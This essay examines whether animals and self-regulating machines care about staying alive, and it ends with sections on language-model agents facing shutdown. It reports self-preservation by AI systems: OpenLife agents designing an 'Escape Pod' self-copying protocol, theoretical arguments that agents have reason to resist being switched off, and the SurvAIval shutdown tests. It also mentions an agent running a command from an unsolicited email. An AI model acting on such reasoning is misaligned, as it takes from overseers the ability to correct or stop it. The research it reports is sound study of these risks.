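The worm's health also matters. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling*, kept worms without food for six hours, then placed them behind a barrier of concentrated glycerol, which can dry them out and kill them, with an attractive smell on the other side. Fasting made many more worms cross, but fasted worms whose guts were infected with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* crossed only about as often as well-fed ones. The infection changed the worms' behaviour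 only when the smell and the barrier conflicted. It did not affect how they moved, how they approached the smell without a barrier, or how they fled from glycerol without the smell.

Lei and colleagues traced this effect to two neurons that release serotonin. Fasting makes these neurons produce a receptor for diacetyl, and the smell then causes them to release a moderate amount of serotonin, which encourages the worm to cross. Infection makes the neurons produce more of the receptor and release too much serotonin, which discourages crossing. When the experimenters raised the amount of receptor in fasted worms without infecting them, they also held back.

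This is more complex than the equation, because signals from the gut and the immune system help set the weights. The worm takes more risks for food when it is short of energy and fewer when it is ill, which plausibly helps it survive. But it still responds to a smell, and would crawl toward diacetyl even with no food nearby.

### Three objections to trade-offs as evidence of feeling

Brown and Birch ask whether trade-offs are evidence of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They consider three objections.

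Nobody has shown that motivational trade-offs require consciousness. The human brain often combines information without our being aware of it, such as when it adjusts our posture. It is unclear whether anyone has tested whether people can make motivational trade-offs unconsciously. Researchers also don't know whether species that make trade-offs tend to pass other proposed tests of sentience. In a commentary titled *When should we ascribe sentience to animals?*, Briffa (2022) argues that most animals gather, process and store information, and that these basic tasks do not require sentience. Brown and Birch accept that a link between trade-offs and consciousness has not been shown, but see this as a reason to look for one.

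Another objection is that trade-offs must be too easy to indicate feeling if the worm *C. elegans* can make them. Brown and Birch reply that nobody can rule out that the worm is sentient, so its success does not by itself discredit the test. They see its wiring as a stronger reason for doubt, because in some cases two sensory neurons feed into a third, and adding up their signals explains the whole choice. A hermit crab takes account of a shell's fit, weight, size and colour, combines sight, touch and memory, and can judge kinds of shell it has never seen. A bee associates heat and sugar with arbitrary colours. The crab and the bee seem to represent things in the world, while the worm seems only to respond to chemicals that reach it.

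The last objection is that pain may make trade-offs harder. Brown argued in an earlier commentary that pain captures attention and crowds out competing needs. Someone who has just stubbed a toe does not calmly weigh the pain against catching a train. In experiments, pain has made people worse at tasks such as telling high tones from low ones. Brown and Birch suggest that pain might interfere with careful reasoning but still drive an older, faster way of choosing, in which the stronger feeling determines the choice.

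They then list seven ways an animal could produce a trade-off:

| Mechanism | How the animal comes to choose | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers its feelings along with other information | Yes |
| Automatic competition of feelings | It has several feelings at once, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
| Capture of attention | Signals compete before they become conscious, and it feels only the winner | Yes |
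| Habits learned through feeling | Past pleasure and pain shaped the habit, but it need not feel anything now | Yes, during learning |
| Unconscious capture | One unconscious state suppresses another | No |
| Habits learned unconsciously | An unconscious reward signal shaped the habit | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution built in a rule that usually balances costs and benefits | No |

Some wasps that lay eggs in caterpillars or aphids use a fixed rule to decide when to leave a patch of these hosts. Their chance of leaving at any moment depends on how many hosts they have found there. The rule balances a good patch now against a possibly better one later, without the wasp having to compare the two.

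Cazalé-Debat and colleagues (2024) found in *Mating proximity blinds threat perception* that dopamine increasingly suppresses a male fruit fly's threat-detecting neurons as his courtship advances. He keeps courting despite a danger because his brain responds to it less, possibly without any awareness of the change, and not because he has weighed the danger and accepted it. An observer could not tell the difference from his behaviour alone.

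Knowing the circuit does not always show whether an animal compares its options consciously, because a conscious comparison would also need neurons that suppress one another. The answer depends on whether the rest of the circuit represents the options. Brown and Birch propose testing whether the reward an animal requires to accept harm differs between situations. If pain felt now has a stronger influence than remembered pain, a bee should require more sugar to stay on a hot feeder than to fly to one. They conclude that the trade-offs in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees provide some evidence of feeling, because they have some of the features that would indicate it. They think the trade-offs in nematodes have none of these features.

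### Learning to avoid harm

An animal with only a fixed rule can leave a place where something hurts it, but it will go back in the next time. An animal that learns can connect the harm with something that was previously neutral or attractive. Shore crabs, for example, hide in dark places to avoid bright light. Barry Magee and Elwood gave them a choice of two dark shelters, one of which delivered a shock every five seconds. On the second trial, most crabs returned to the shelter they had first chosen, even if they had received shocks there. On the third trial, crabs that had just received shocks were more likely to switch.

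A standard rule from research on learning can reproduce this pattern. Let *V* be the value of a shelter, *r* the result of the latest visit, and *α* the speed of learning. After each visit,

new *V* = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*).

Suppose the chosen shelter starts with a value of 0.6 and the other with 0.2, a shock counts as −1, and *α* is 0.2. After one shock, the first shelter's value is 0.6 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0.28, which is still higher than 0.2, so the crab goes back. A second shock lowers the value to about 0.02, which is below 0.2, so the crab switches.

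The crab learned the rule "avoid the shelter on the left" itself, without a designer or its ancestors specifying it. To learn it, though, the crab needed something that makes a shock count as −1, which it probably inherited. Learned avoidance is therefore evidence that the animal has a standard of better and worse that it can apply to new situations, but not that it feels anything, since a computer can run the same equation.

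The crabs' learning was also limited. When the experimenters moved them to a different position or swapped the visual cues, the results showed that the crabs had learned which way to walk, not what the shelter looked like. In another experiment, only one shelter was available at a time, and the crabs never learned to tell the two apart, though they left the shelter with the shocks faster on later trials.

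Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, studied learning and trade-offs together by varying the brightness of the tank and the strength of the shock in the shelter. On later trials, crabs were more likely to enter the shelter if the light was bright and the earlier shocks had been weak or absent. The crabs decided before the next shock, so they must have used their memory of earlier ones, as the bees did with heat.

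Insects learn to avoid harm too. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, reports that fruit flies can learn from a single trial to avoid a smell paired with a shock, and remember the link a day later. Cockroaches and honeybees learn to stay away from places where they received shocks.

Shocks can also change an animal's priorities more generally. In the studies Elwood reviewed in 2025, crayfish shocked in the open preferred dark hiding places for up to about an hour. Small crustaceans called amphipods did the same, and shocked amphipods survived better than others among predatory fish. Drugs that reduce anxiety in people weakened this preference in both animals. The evidence from painkillers is less convincing. Morphine made shore crabs move less, but did not make them more willing to enter a shelter where they had been shocked. Elwood points out that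 crabs might regulate pain without opioids, though he admits that researchers would have counted a positive result as evidence of pain.

### Avoidance learning without awareness

Some avoidance learning needs no brain. Elwood's 2012 review mentions crabs that, after experimenters had removed their brains, learned to hold up a leg to avoid a shock. The learning apparently took place in clusters of nerve cells in the thorax. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues reported similar results in rats with severed spinal cords. The rats received a shock to a hind leg whenever it straightened, and they learned to keep it bent. Other rats that received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position did not. Few scientists think a severed cord feels anything, though it is possible.

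People can learn to avoid harm without knowing why. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with severe memory loss. He had pricked her with a hidden pin while shaking her hand, and she later refused to shake hands with him, although she could not remember the pin. She presumably felt the prick, so her refusal resembles what Brown and Birch list as a habit learned through feeling.

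Robert Clark and Larry Squire found in 1998 that the timing of a harm can affect whether people learn to anticipate it without noticing what predicts it. Volunteers heard a tone and then felt a puff of air on the eye. If the puff came while the tone was still sounding, people learned to blink in advance whether or not they noticed that the tone predicted the puff. If there was a short gap between the two, only those who noticed learned. Awareness here means knowing that the tone predicts the puff, since all the volunteers could feel the puff itself. Other researchers have disputed how much the human result depends on this awareness. Fruit flies can also learn across such a gap, but that may not require awareness, because a fly's brain could link the two events in another way.

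### Avoiding harm and understanding death

A hermit crab that leaves its shell escapes the shocks but exposes itself to predators, which are far more likely to kill it. If the crab understood this risk and wanted above all to survive, it might do better to stay in the shell. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for electrical stimulation of a rewarding part of the brain. Some chose the stimulation so often that they starved. An animal can therefore act on motives that usually help keep it alive without having survival as its goal.

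An animal might need some idea of death to avoid harm for the sake of staying alive. The Spanish philosopher Susana Monsó argues in *Playing Possum* (2024) that scientists have set the standard too high by looking for an adult human's concept, which includes the knowledge that every living thing dies. Her minimal concept requires an animal to understand only that a dead individual no longer does what living ones of its kind do, and that this loss is permanent. The animal doesn't need to know that it will die itself.

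Reacting to corpses doesn't show that an animal cares about its own existence. Ants carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, but in the 1950s the biologist Edward O. Wilson and colleagues showed that they do so in response to chemicals such as oleic acid. When the researchers dabbed oleic acid on live ants, their nestmates carried them off too, even though they were kicking.

Chimpanzees are more flexible. In 2018 a group in Uganda's Budongo forest met a newborn with albinism and gave the alarm calls they use for dangerous animals. After some killed it, others came close, sniffed the body and stroked its fur. They evidently no longer expected it to behave like a living animal, which fits the first part of Monsó's concept. It is harder to tell whether they thought the change was permanent. Chimpanzee mothers sometimes carry a dead infant for weeks, which might mean they expect it to recover,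 or that they know it is dead and cannot bear to leave it.

Monsó's best-known argument concerns the opossum, which responds to some attacks by going limp, drooling, letting its tongue hang out and giving off a foul smell, while its temperature drops and its breathing slows. She argues that natural selection would not have produced such a detailed imitation of a corpse unless predators had some concept of death, though the opossum itself need not have one. The argument is suggestive, but a predator could lose interest in prey that stops moving and dislike meat that smells rotten without connecting the two. Predators do have many chances to learn that prey that has stopped struggling for good never runs away.

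### Whether caring about one's own life requires a concept of death

In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Michael Tooley argued that wanting to go on existing as a subject of experiences requires a concept of oneself as such a subject, because nobody can want something they have no way of thinking about. On this view, a cat that runs from a dog wants to get away from the dog and has not thought about staying alive, even though running has that result. If Tooley is right, the experiments on crabs and bees could show at most that the animals care about shocks, heat, shells and sugar.

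The opposite view is that an animal can care about its life by caring about the things its life consists of. Jonas thought that concern for one's own existence begins with metabolism, long before anyone can think about death. A newborn baby has no concept of death either, yet its struggle for breath seems to have something to do with its continued existence. A defender of Tooley can reply that the baby wants air, not survival, since it would stop struggling if a drug took away the feeling of suffocation, even though it was still dying.

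That reply is right about what the baby wants, but it doesn't show that the baby is indifferent to its own life. Much of the disagreement is about what "caring" means. Threats can be bad for an animal and move it to act even if it has no concept of death, but it needs one to grasp that it could cease to exist. Even Monsó's minimal concept isn't enough for that, because an animal could apply it only to others. A chimpanzee who understands that a dead companion will never get up again would also have to realize that the same could happen to her, and the observations of chimpanzees described here can all be explained without that realization.

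## Machines built to keep their own variables within limits

Nobody designed the hermit crab, so researchers have to infer from its choices what matters to it. With a self-regulating machine, an engineer picks a quantity, sets limits for it and builds the machine to keep it within them, so researchers already know what the machine regulates and how. If such a machine still does not care about its own existence, they should be able to say what it lacks.

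### Ashby's homeostat

Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House hospital in Gloucester, finished his homeostat in March 1948. He made its four boxes from Royal Air Force bomb-control units, and on each box a magnet swung like a compass needle. The position of each magnet determined how much current its box sent to coils in all four boxes, including its own. These currents moved the magnets, so pushing one magnet disturbed all four.

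Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive, such as its temperature. In the homeostat, the angles of the four needles represented these variables.

Whether the needles came back to the centre after a push depended on the connections between the boxes. Two boxes are enough to see why. Let *x* and *y* be the distances of two needles from the centre, *a* the effect of *y* on *x*, and *b* the effect of *x* on *y*. In a simplified model,

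- d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *ay*
- d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + *bx*

The needles return to the centre if *ab* < 1. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a push on the first needle comes back through the second at twice the size, and both needles run to the ends of their scales. If *b* is 0.3 instead, the push comes back at 0.6 of its size and dies away. If *b* is −1, the push comes back in the opposite direction, and the needles also settle.

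Ashby let the machine find stable connections instead of working them out himself. According to Strix Research, a website that retells his account, each box had a switch with 25 positions, and he took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers. Four switches give 25<sup>4</sup> = 390,625 combinations. When a needle swung beyond about 45°, a relay closed and the switch moved on one position at regular intervals until the needle came back. So the homeostat had one feedback loop that moved the needles and a second that rewired the first at random whenever it failed to keep them within limits. Ashby called a system with this second loop "ultrastable".

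He then interfered with it in ways that would make an ordinary controller fail. He reversed a connection, so that its corrections now made the error worse, and he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so they had to move together. In both cases the switches stepped for a while and the needles settled again.

This method becomes very slow in large systems. If each of 100 parts has an even chance of being right on any trial, and all must be right at once, the search takes about 2<sup>100</sup> trials on average, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years at one trial per second. If each part can instead find its right state separately and keep it, the search takes a few minutes. Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system must consist of mostly independent parts. The homeostat also had no memory, so it had to search again when an old problem came back.

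In 1949 Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that Ashby considered the homeostat the closest thing to a synthetic human brain that anyone had designed. He explained that calculating machines merely take orders. The contrast was fair, because nobody specified which wiring the homeostat should use, and "it only follows its programming" is a rather poor description of it. But Ashby did decide that the needles should stay near the centre, and the boxes would not have been harmed if the needles had stuck at the ends of their scales for a year.

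### Grey Walter's tortoises

A battery-powered robot can run out of charge. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two such robots, the tortoises Elmer and Elsie, in December 1949. Each had a photocell, a touch contact under its shell, a driving motor, a steering motor, and two valves (vacuum tubes) that represented two nerve cells. In the dark, a tortoise wandered in loops. It drove toward a moderate light and veered away from a very bright one. If it bumped into something, the valves began to oscillate, which made it push and turn until it was free. It could not respond to light while this was happening.

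Walter built a hutch with a battery charger and a 20-watt lamp inside. A freshly charged tortoise stayed out because the lamp was too bright for it. As the battery ran down, the valves amplified the photocell's signal less, so the tortoise responded to the same lamp as it would to a moderate light and drove in. The charger cut off its motors until the battery was full. Then the lamp was too bright again, and the tortoise left.

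The tortoise had no battery gauge, but its amplifier's gain fell as the battery drained. Because the brightness of a lamp falls with the square of the distance, the distance at which the lamp started to repel the tortoise was proportional to the square root of the gain. A tortoise that turned back 60 cm from the lamp on a full battery would turn back at 30 cm once the gain had fallen to a quarter, which might be close enough to touch the charger. A weaker amplifier should also make distant lamps harder to detect, so a tortoise far from the hutch would have more trouble finding it as its battery ran down.

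Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), used Walter's unpublished notes, photographs and a BBC newsreel to check how well the tortoises' recharging scheme worked. He considers the scheme sound in principle, but found no record that a tortoise ever completed the full cycle. Long-exposure photographs do show Elsie finding her way into the hutch. In the newsreel she heads straight home, but somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering to get a straight path. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, left to themselves, would "perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement hutch. One of the most famous early machines said to feed itself may therefore never have done so without help.

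Walter also suggested that the tortoises recognised themselves. Each had a headlamp that went out when the photocell detected a light. In front of a mirror, the tortoise would detect its own lamp and switch it off, and with the light gone the lamp would come back on. As this repeated, the tortoise would flicker and jig. Holland points out that in the surviving photograph Elsie is carrying a candle much brighter than the headlamp, so the tortoise was probably approaching the candle's reflection and bumping into the glass. Even if a tortoise did respond to its own lamp in a mirror, the lamp circuit could produce the flickering and jigging without any idea of a self.

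### A robot with two needs

Later robots recharge reliably, and some can balance this against another need. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots*, built a controller that reads a robot's charge and temperature. The controller simulates a flock of simple agents moving around a square with two attractors, one for charging and one for escaping heat. The sensor readings set how strongly each attractor pulls. Once more than half the flock is within seven units of the centre of one attractor, the robot acts on that need. The controller retrieves from memory the colour of lamp that marks the charging stations or the hot areas, and the robot steers toward or away from that colour.

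Both in simulation and on a real robot, the controller kept the battery charged even when the charging station was in a hot area. Outwardly, this is a lot like the behavior of the bumblebees that fed at hot feeders when the sugar was good enough. Very few people would say that the robot feels the heat, which supports Brown and Birch's view that how an animal makes a trade-off matters more than whether it makes one.

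### Di Paolo's robot with inverted vision

People who wear spectacles that distort or reverse their vision stumble at first, but many adapt if they keep the spectacles on. The psychologist J. G. Taylor described such an experiment in 1962. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, a later modelling paper, calls Ezequiel Di Paolo's 2000 experiment with a simulated robot a minimal replication.

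The robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network. Like Ashby's boxes, each neuron had a range of activity that counted as normal. While a neuron stayed in this range, its connections did not change. When it left the range, they did, by rules of roughly this form:

change in *w* = *η* × *p* × *z*<sub>1</sub> × *z*<sub>2</sub>

Here *w* is the strength of a connection, *η* is a learning rate, and *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the firing rates of the two neurons it joins. The factor *p* is zero inside the normal range and grows outside it. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks for both approaching lights and keeping the neurons within range.

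Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right sensors, which made it turn away from lights. Its neurons left their normal range, its connections began to change, and after a long time it approached lights again. The evolutionary algorithm had never exposed the robot's ancestors to swapped sensors.

The rule for changing connections does not refer to light, so it is surprising that making the neurons stable again should restore the right behaviour. Di Paolo's explanation is that the algorithm had favoured networks whose neurons were stable while the robot approached lights. When the robot lost the behaviour, it usually lost the stability too, and it was likely to regain them together. This was not guaranteed, because a network could also become stable while the robot ignored the light. The experiment is impressive evidence that keeping internal variables in range can produce useful behaviour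 that nobody specified. It is much weaker evidence about survival, since the light did not supply the robot with energy and losing it did no damage.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward, and the programmer decides what counts as reward. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that for an animal the reward comes from its own physiology. They defined "drive" as a measure of how far the body's internal variables are from their targets, and reward as the fall in drive that an action brings about. In a simple version with one variable, energy *H*, and a target of 100,

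drive = (100 − *H*)<sup>2</sup>

reward = drive before − drive after

The same meal of 20 units is then worth very different amounts:

| Energy before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,600 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 70 | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 95 | 25 | 225 | −200 |

If the animal is *d* units short and eats *k* units, the reward is *k*(2*d* − *k*). The hungrier the animal, the more it gains from eating. Food is rewarding only while the shortage is more than half the meal, so the animal doesn't need a separate rule for when to stop.

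Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that maximises this kind of reward keeps its body stable, provided that it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Let *D*<sub>*t*</sub> be the drive at time *t*, and let each step of delay multiply the value of a reward by *γ*, a number below 1. The total reward is

(*D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*(*D*<sub>1</sub> − *D*<sub>2</sub>) + *γ*<sup>2</sup>(*D*<sub>2</sub> − *D*<sub>3</sub>) + …

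= *D*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − *γ*)(*D*<sub>1</sub> + *γD*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*D*<sub>3</sub> + …)

The animal cannot change *D*<sub>0</sub>, so it can get more reward only by making the later drives smaller. If *γ* were 1, all the drives except the first and last would cancel, so a month of starvation on the way to the target would not reduce the total reward. With *γ* = 0.9, going from 40 to 100 in one step gives a total reward of 3,600, while going there in two equal steps gives 2,700 + 0.9 × 900 = 3,510. The model can also explain why rats that have learned to expect an injection of alcohol, which cools the body, start to warm themselves in advance, since this keeps the total drive lower.

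If "energy" were renamed "score", the program would be playing a game in which the target is exactly 100 points and each point earns less reward as the score approaches 100. Every number in the table and everything the program learns would stay the same. The equations therefore describe how a need would guide behaviour, but they don't make the variable a need.

An animal without energy dies, but zero is an ordinary value in the equation, where the drive is 10,000 at zero and 14,400 at −20. To make zero fatal, the programmer has to add a line that ends the run, and many games also end when the score reaches zero. The argument from renaming fails only when the number is a reading from something like a real battery, because a robot with a flat battery stops regardless of the number's label in the program.

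### Man and Damasio's vulnerable machines

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers build robots that have something to lose. Engineers usually try to make robots hard to damage. Man and Damasio suggested using soft materials that can tear or overheat, with sensors throughout to detect when this happens. They thought a robot that monitored and protected such a body might develop something equivalent to feelings, and so have its own reasons to act. They did not build the robot. Their argument depends only partly on the soft material, since a hard robot can break too, but soft material can give the robot much more detailed information about its own condition.

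In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, and let what a network recognised raise or lower its own learning rate, so mistakes could harm its ability to learn. They then kept changing which label belonged to which image. The vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

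This shows that vulnerability need not handicap a learner, but it is less clear that vulnerability is what helped. When the labels change, a network suddenly makes many mistakes, and if these disturb its learning rate, it may drop its old associations sooner. If that is the explanation, an ordinary network with a rule to learn faster after mistakes should do about as well, though nobody would call that rule a need.

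### From mortality to care for others

Damasio is also a co-author of a more ambitious argument. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, maintain that mortal machines would come to care for themselves and, eventually, for others. They take two conditions from Heidegger and restate them in the language of reinforcement learning. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, so that events can change its sensors, its motors and even the way it makes decisions. "Being-towards-death" means that it drifts toward terminal states, from which no action leads anywhere else, unless it does something about it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

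1. An agent under these conditions must act to stay out of terminal states if it is to last.
2. In an unpredictable world, the best way to do this for a long time is to keep many options open.
3. Other agents can open or close those options, and cooperation usually opens more of them than conflict does.
4. An agent that depends on reliable partners has reason to protect their options as well, and may come to treat the partners as part of itself.

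For the second step they use a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the choice of action can carry about the resulting state. If each action has only one possible result, this is log<sub>2</sub> *n*, where *n* is the number of different states the agent can bring about. A robot that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a broken wheel leaves it able to reach only two, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. In a terminal state only one result is possible, so empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0.

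However, having options is different from staying alive. A tardigrade that dries out gives up nearly all its options, which lets it survive for years. An agent that valued only its options would refuse to dry out, even when that was the safest course.

Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a framework without simulations, but they cite two sets of simulations by other researchers as support. In the first, by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024), simulated agents try to make their future as varied as possible. They get no reward for surviving, but death allows no variety, so they avoid it. When short of energy they go straight to food, and otherwise they roam. Survival is only a means to variety for these agents, so they should accept some risk of death if it opens up enough possibilities.

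The second set, by Yoshida and Man (2024), bears directly on care. Two agents each had to keep an internal variable in balance to survive. Seeing its partner's condition was not enough to make an agent help. It helped only when its own drive also included the partner's deviation. The drive defined two sections back explains this result. If one agent is at 90 and its partner is at 40, giving the partner 20 units raises the first agent's drive by 800, from 100 to 900, and lowers the partner's by 2,000. Giving is therefore a mistake if only the first agent's own drive counts, but a net gain of 1,200 if both drives count equally.

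Christov-Moore and colleagues read this as evidence that care depends on extending the boundaries of the self. But the result also counts against their argument, which was meant to explain how those boundaries come to extend. Both agents were mortal and lived in the same world, yet neither helped the other until the experimenters added the other's needs to its drive. Longer-lived agents that had to rely on each other might learn to help, but these simulations do not show that.

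They also concede that a machine with a motive to persist might resist being switched off or corrected. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might accept correction because it shares our priorities. The second claim seems optimistic, since humans share one another's vulnerability and still fight over food.

### OpenLife: language models that have to pay their way

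Most of these machines ran in environments their builders had made. But in *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put six language-model agents on the open internet and left them to keep themselves funded. Each agent had a long-term memory, tools, access to online accounts and a way to receive payments, but no assigned task. Every call to the underlying model drew on a budget, and an empty budget counted as death. At the start, the agents had a fixed balance of $600 and were supposed to run until it was gone.

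None of the agents earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June, on day 85 of the project, an agent called sami sold a book of its own essays to a stranger for $5. This was the first money any of them had earned outside a task set by the researchers.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The internet is built for people, with phone checks and puzzles that keep programs out. The agents were also much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them persist than at solving problems they were given. Early on, for example, a timer woke sami every five minutes, including dozens of times a night, and sami spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and only later let the agents set it themselves.

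The agents changed their behaviour under pressure. They saved, waited, and gave up mass posting that nobody read. After one of them ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email, they began to keep a record of which contacts they could trust. They also devised an "Escape Pod" protocol that required the group to confirm that an agent's host computer had failed before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere.

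It is hard to say how much of this came from the budget, because the researchers also changed the agents' instructions. The software they started from told the agent that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April they removed this and told the agent it was "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues say they cannot separate what emerged from what the new description encouraged. The agents could also read about the project online. It would be far more informative to compare agents with the same instructions, giving only some of them a budget that could run out.

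### Who chose the variable?

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that a variable the designer has chosen is not a need of the machine's. The designer also sets the variable's limits and builds in a response, so if the variable leaves those limits, the machine has failed by the designer's standard. Di Paolo came to a similar view of his own robot, since one could just as easily breed networks whose neurons were stable when the robot ran away from lights, and the robot would then "need" darkness.

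One reply is that natural selection set the range of human body temperature and the responses that maintain it. If a robot doesn't count as caring about its continued existence because something outside it set its limits, then people shouldn't count either.

The reply works against any version of the objection that depends on where the limits came from, since even a cat made in a laboratory would need food. A better version of the objection concerns what happens when the variable leaves its limits. When a person gets too hot, proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. Evolution shaped those proteins, but no separate rule was needed to make coagulation count as failure. In a typical simulation, the programmer has to write such a rule and can delete it.

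A useful test is to delete the rule that ends a run when the agent's energy reaches zero. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent then carries on with negative energy. The homeostat had no such rule, and nothing happened to its boxes when the needles went out of range. Walter's tortoise does better on this test because it could not move on a flat battery, whatever Walter decided.

OpenLife falls in between. The budget is more than a label, because somebody has to pay for the computing. The basic income does not show that the agents' deaths were make-believe, just as a zookeeper feeding a lion does not show that lions have no need of food. The more important difference is that the researchers could have removed the budget from the program and paid the bills directly, and the agents would have run just as well, whereas a zookeeper cannot remove a lion's metabolism.

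A simulated system could still have needs, since nobody has to specify what destroys a glider in the Game of Life. Froese and Ziemke ask for a system that maintains itself, as a glider does, and also regulates its behaviour accordingly. Di Paolo suggested that habits might be a start. If a robot's behaviour sustained the pattern in its network that produced that behaviour, and the pattern faded without it, the robot would have something to lose that nobody had chosen for it.

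The table applies the five readings of "it cares about continuing to exist" to the machines.

| Machine | Acts so as to keep going | Keeping going is its goal or function | The goal is its own | Threats are bad for it and move it to act | Feels concern or grasps its possible end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | No, it centres its needles | No | No | No | No |
| Walter's tortoise | In part, with no record of a full cycle | Yes, by design | Disputed | Disputed | No sign of it |
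| Robot with two needs | Yes, as regards charge | Yes, by design | Disputed | Disputed | No sign of it |
| Di Paolo's robot | No, it stabilises its neurons | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Homeostatic learner in a simulation | Only if running out ends the run | Only if running out ends the run | No | No | No sign of it |
| Man, Damasio and Neven's network | It protects its ability to learn | In part | Disputed | Disputed | No sign of it |
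| OpenLife agent | Yes, but not well enough | Yes, by budget and instructions | Disputed | Disputed | Writes about its end, feeling unknown |

"Disputed" refers to different disagreements for different machines. People disagree about whether stopping is bad for a battery-powered robot that anyone can recharge and restart. For the network, they disagree about whether a learning rate can matter to a program at all. Those who think a system must make or repair its own parts to have goals would answer "no" for every machine in the table.

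The OpenLife agents are the only ones with an entry other than "no" in the last column. The Escape Pod protocol distinguishes between a computer that has failed and an agent that could continue elsewhere, and an agent needs at least some way of representing its own end to help design such a protocol. But language models learn from a great deal of human writing about death, so they could produce such a plan without any concern for their own survival. It is also unclear what would end if an agent's budget ran out. Its memory files and the model that runs it would still exist, so somebody could restart it a year later, and it would have lost only that time.

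## Tests of language-model agents that face shutdown

The OpenLife agents had to keep themselves funded. In most other experiments with language models, an agent learns that somebody is about to shut it down, replace it or delete it, and researchers record what it does next.

A language model at first predicts the next word of a text more or less at random, and training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions come close to what people wrote. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks such as programming, which strengthens whatever led to success. The model's rules are in those numbers, and nobody wrote them out. The model itself only produces text, but it becomes an agent when another program carries out commands in that text, such as opening a file or sending an email, and shows the model the results. An agent with such tools may be able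 to prevent its own shutdown, whereas a chatbot can at most object.

### Why most goals give a reason to keep running

An agent could resist shutdown without any wish to survive. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems with quite different goals would have a drive toward self-protection. His standard example is a robot that plays chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) spells out the reasoning:

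1. The robot chooses whatever leads to the most good chess.
2. If somebody unplugs it, it plays no more chess.
3. So it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, although nobody gave it that goal.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, adds that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim. For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of four final states, one of which is shutdown, and its goal gives each state a different score. If a goal scores shutdown highest, swapping that score with the score of any one of the other states produces a goal that favours that state, in which the agent is still running. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that don't, so only one in four goals favours shutdown. With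 *n* other final states, the share is 1/(*n* + 1).

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), traces the tendency to avoid shutdown to symmetries in the environment, and its proof does not mention fear or instinct. Shutdown is one outcome, and it cuts the agent off from all the others. The swapping argument would work equally well for any other single state, so it does not depend on anything special about survival.

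The theorem is about the best possible behaviour for most goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner himself has warned against assuming that trained systems pursue reward. It also cites work by Krakovna and Kramar that extends the argument to goals an agent learns in training. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real models behave this way.

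If the argument is right about an agent, the agent tries to keep running only as a means to finishing its task, as a cleaning robot recharges only so that it can clean. This can be tested, because such an agent should stop resisting shutdown once its task is finished, cancelled or safely handed over, while an agent that valued its continued existence as an end in itself should keep resisting.

### SurvAIval

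*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study designed to separate these motives. It includes 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself. In one, a hospital's pharmacy agent has to report its own faulty dose checks, knowing that the report will get it deactivated. The study used another AI model to judge the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules to check the record of its actions for the necessary step.

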